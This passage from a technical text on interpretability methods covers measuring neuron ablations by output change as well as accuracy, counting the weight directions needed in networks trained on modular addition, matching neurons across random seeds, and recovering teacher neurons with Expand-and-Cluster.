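Total accuracy can also hide damage to one class. In another study cited there, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a class-selective unit lowered accuracy for some classes, though not always the unit's preferred class, and that higher accuracy for other classes often offset the drop. This problem would be severe in the decoder, where completely losing one of 512 equally common features adds at most 1/512 of the loss of a network that outputs only zeros. We should therefore measure the error for feature 7 to see whether a clean neuron for that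 feature matters.

### When accuracy stays the same because margins have grown

A correct answer with a larger margin can survive a larger disturbance. Suppose removing part of a network lowers the correct output by 0.1 and raises the best wrong one by 0.1, so the margin falls by 0.2. The same change makes a margin of 0.025 negative, which changes the answer, but only reduces a margin of 0.47 to 0.27.

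Mehendale and Chopra found that this can make a network look simpler than it is. They split the first-layer weights of their networks with 128 squaring neurons into 128 directions, ordered by strength, and kept only the strongest k. They then counted how many directions they needed under two criteria. One was to keep 99% of the network's accuracy on unseen pairs. The other was to keep the outputs within 10%, which means

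‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1·‖f‖

where f is the list of all outputs for the unseen pairs and f_k is the same list after the reduction.

| Step | Directions for 99% of accuracy | Directions for outputs within 10% | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 119 | 122 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 65 | 122 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 127 | 0.61 |

After the network generalizes, it seems to need only about half as many directions to maintain its accuracy, though it still needs as many as before to produce the same outputs. The other directions still shaped the outputs at step 20,000, but the margins had become large enough that removing those directions didn't change the answers.

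The networks need so many directions because of their training targets. They trained on squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. The Fourier transform of each target has equal power in all 97 entries. Leaving out one frequency removes two of these entries and changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is more than the 10% limit.

Untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels needed 116 and 123 directions by the same criterion, so a high count isn't evidence that a network has learned the task. The controls also show that the drop to 65 reflects the choice of criterion.

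A fall in the number of directions can also be real. In the transformers that generalized, the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% fell from 27–53 per weight matrix to 8–13. Measuring by accuracy instead gave similar final counts. In networks with one hidden layer trained with cross-entropy (a loss that mainly rewards a high output for the correct answer relative to the others), the count based on outputs also fell, but mostly long after the networks had generalized.

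Directions that a network doesn't need for high accuracy can still affect its accuracy. At step 100,000, Mehendale and Chopra added noise 30% as large as the pre-activations to the directions that weren't needed for 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71%, whereas the same amount of noise in the needed directions lowered it only to 92%.

The margin problem affects the removal of single neurons too. We can avoid it by reporting the relative change in the outputs, ‖f without the neuron − f‖/‖f‖, next to the change in accuracy. In a network with one hidden layer, the change in the outputs is the neuron's contribution to them. It is better to compare these changes across neurons than to call a neuron unused whenever its change is below a fixed limit of 10%. If 128 neurons made equal and uncorrelated contributions, removing any one would change the outputs by 1/√128, or about 9%, so all of them would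 appear unused.

However, with cross-entropy, adding the same number to all the outputs for an input changes neither the loss nor the network's answer. Mehendale and Chopra therefore averaged each network's outputs for each input and subtracted that average from each of those outputs before comparing them.

### Matching neurons between seeds

A neuron that reappears in networks trained from other random starting values is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Checking this requires matching neurons across networks, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. For each neuron in one network, Chen and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity between its weights and those of any neuron in another. This method allows several neurons to share the same match, so a group of duplicates may appear to agree with a single neuron. Requiring each neuron to have its own partner prevents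 this.

As with feature recovery, random neurons give the baseline. Their similarity is about 0.4 for 1,024 neurons in 64 dimensions, so 0.5 would be weak evidence. The inputs must also mean the same thing in both networks. For two decoders, we have to either use the same projection matrix P or compare which features have clean neurons instead of comparing weights.

Agreement between networks shows that training regularly produces a neuron, but the neuron may still not be clean. The rare units in the sparse autoencoders described earlier had almost the same direction in separately trained networks, yet nobody identified their feature.

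A lack of agreement doesn't show that neurons are mixed, either. Modular addition explains why. If we multiply a, b and c by the same nonzero number m, the task stays the same, because

m·a + m·b = m·(a + b) (mod p)

This relabelling turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency m·k. For a prime p, we can turn any frequency into any other this way, so the task itself doesn't favour any frequency. Which frequencies become strong in a network depends on its random starting weights and the training pairs.

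Mehendale and Chopra compared all 105 pairs of their 15 networks with one hidden layer. The networks used most of the 48 frequencies, but their strongest ones differed. The average overlap (the number of shared frequencies divided by the number that appear in either set) was 0.05, compared with about 0.06 for two random sets of five frequencies.

The researchers then tested whether one network's output weights could use another's neurons:

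1. They recorded the activity of network A's 128 neurons on its training pairs, and did the same for network B.
2. They found the rotation that brought A's activity as close as possible to B's.
3. They applied this rotation to A's activity on unseen pairs and passed the result to B's output weights.

Accuracy on unseen pairs was 95.8% with the rotation and 1.0%, which is chance level, without it. A rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable values, so it might have created the agreement by itself. The controls make this unlikely, because accuracy stayed between 0.6% and 1.4% when network A was untrained, had trained on shuffled labels or had learned modular multiplication instead.

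The networks therefore encode what they need for addition in equivalent ways, even though they favour different frequencies. But a rotation mixes neurons, so a clean neuron in one network could correspond to a mixture of neurons in the other rather than to a single counterpart.

The agreement may also be limited to the activity that affects the answer. Linear CKA, a common similarity score, compares two layers by which inputs produce similar activity in each, and rotating a layer doesn't change the score. It averaged 0.10 between networks that had generalized, less than the 0.14 between two untrained ones. Judged by CKA alone, the networks would have seemed to have little in common.

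To compare individual neurons in modular addition, we should use properties that don't depend on the frequency. Two networks can have the same share of periodic neurons, similar IPR distributions and the same relationship between input and output shifts even if they share no frequencies.

### Recovering the neurons of a known network

Agreement between seeds is stronger evidence when we know which neurons should appear. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, started with a known network, the teacher, and tried to recover its neurons from others trained to reproduce its outputs, the students:

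1. Train several students with more hidden neurons than the teacher. With four times as many, they reliably reached a loss near zero, whereas students without extra neurons got stuck at a higher loss.
2. Pool the neurons from all the students and measure the distances between their incoming weight vectors.
3. Group similar vectors by hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step.
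4. Discard groups that are too small or whose vectors are not well aligned. Each remaining group represents one neuron of the teacher.

The researchers tested the method on 150 synthetic problems of varying difficulty and on trained networks with one or more hidden layers. They report that it recovered the weights with less than 10% excess neurons in a layer.

The method can recover a neuron only up to changes that leave the network's function the same. Besides reordering and rescaling, these include reversing the sign of a ReLU neuron's weights, because

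max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z)

A student can therefore represent a teacher neuron using one with negated weights and bias, as long as other neurons supply the missing linear part, z. Matching neurons by cosine similarity alone would give this pair a score of −1 and miss the connection.

The extra neurons in a student with zero loss also fall into a few types. Some are duplicates, with the same incoming weights as a teacher neuron and outgoing weights that add up to that neuron's. Others have zero incoming weights and contribute only a constant. Still others form groups with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero, so each group contributes nothing.

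Removing these cancelling neurons one at a time creates the opposite problem from redundancy. If two have outgoing weights of 5 and −5, removing either one causes a large error, so both look important, but removing both changes nothing. We can find both these pairs and the duplicates by checking for neurons with nearly identical incoming weights before an ablation.

Matching works well here because a student with zero loss must contain every teacher neuron at least once, up to sign and scale. The sparse feature decoder has no such guarantee because it can't reach zero loss, and clean and mixed decoders can have nearly the same loss. A neuron that doesn't reappear in another decoder may therefore still be clean.

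Recovering a neuron also doesn't tell us whether it is monosemantic. If one of the teacher's neurons responds to two unrelated features, every successful student will have a neuron that responds to both.
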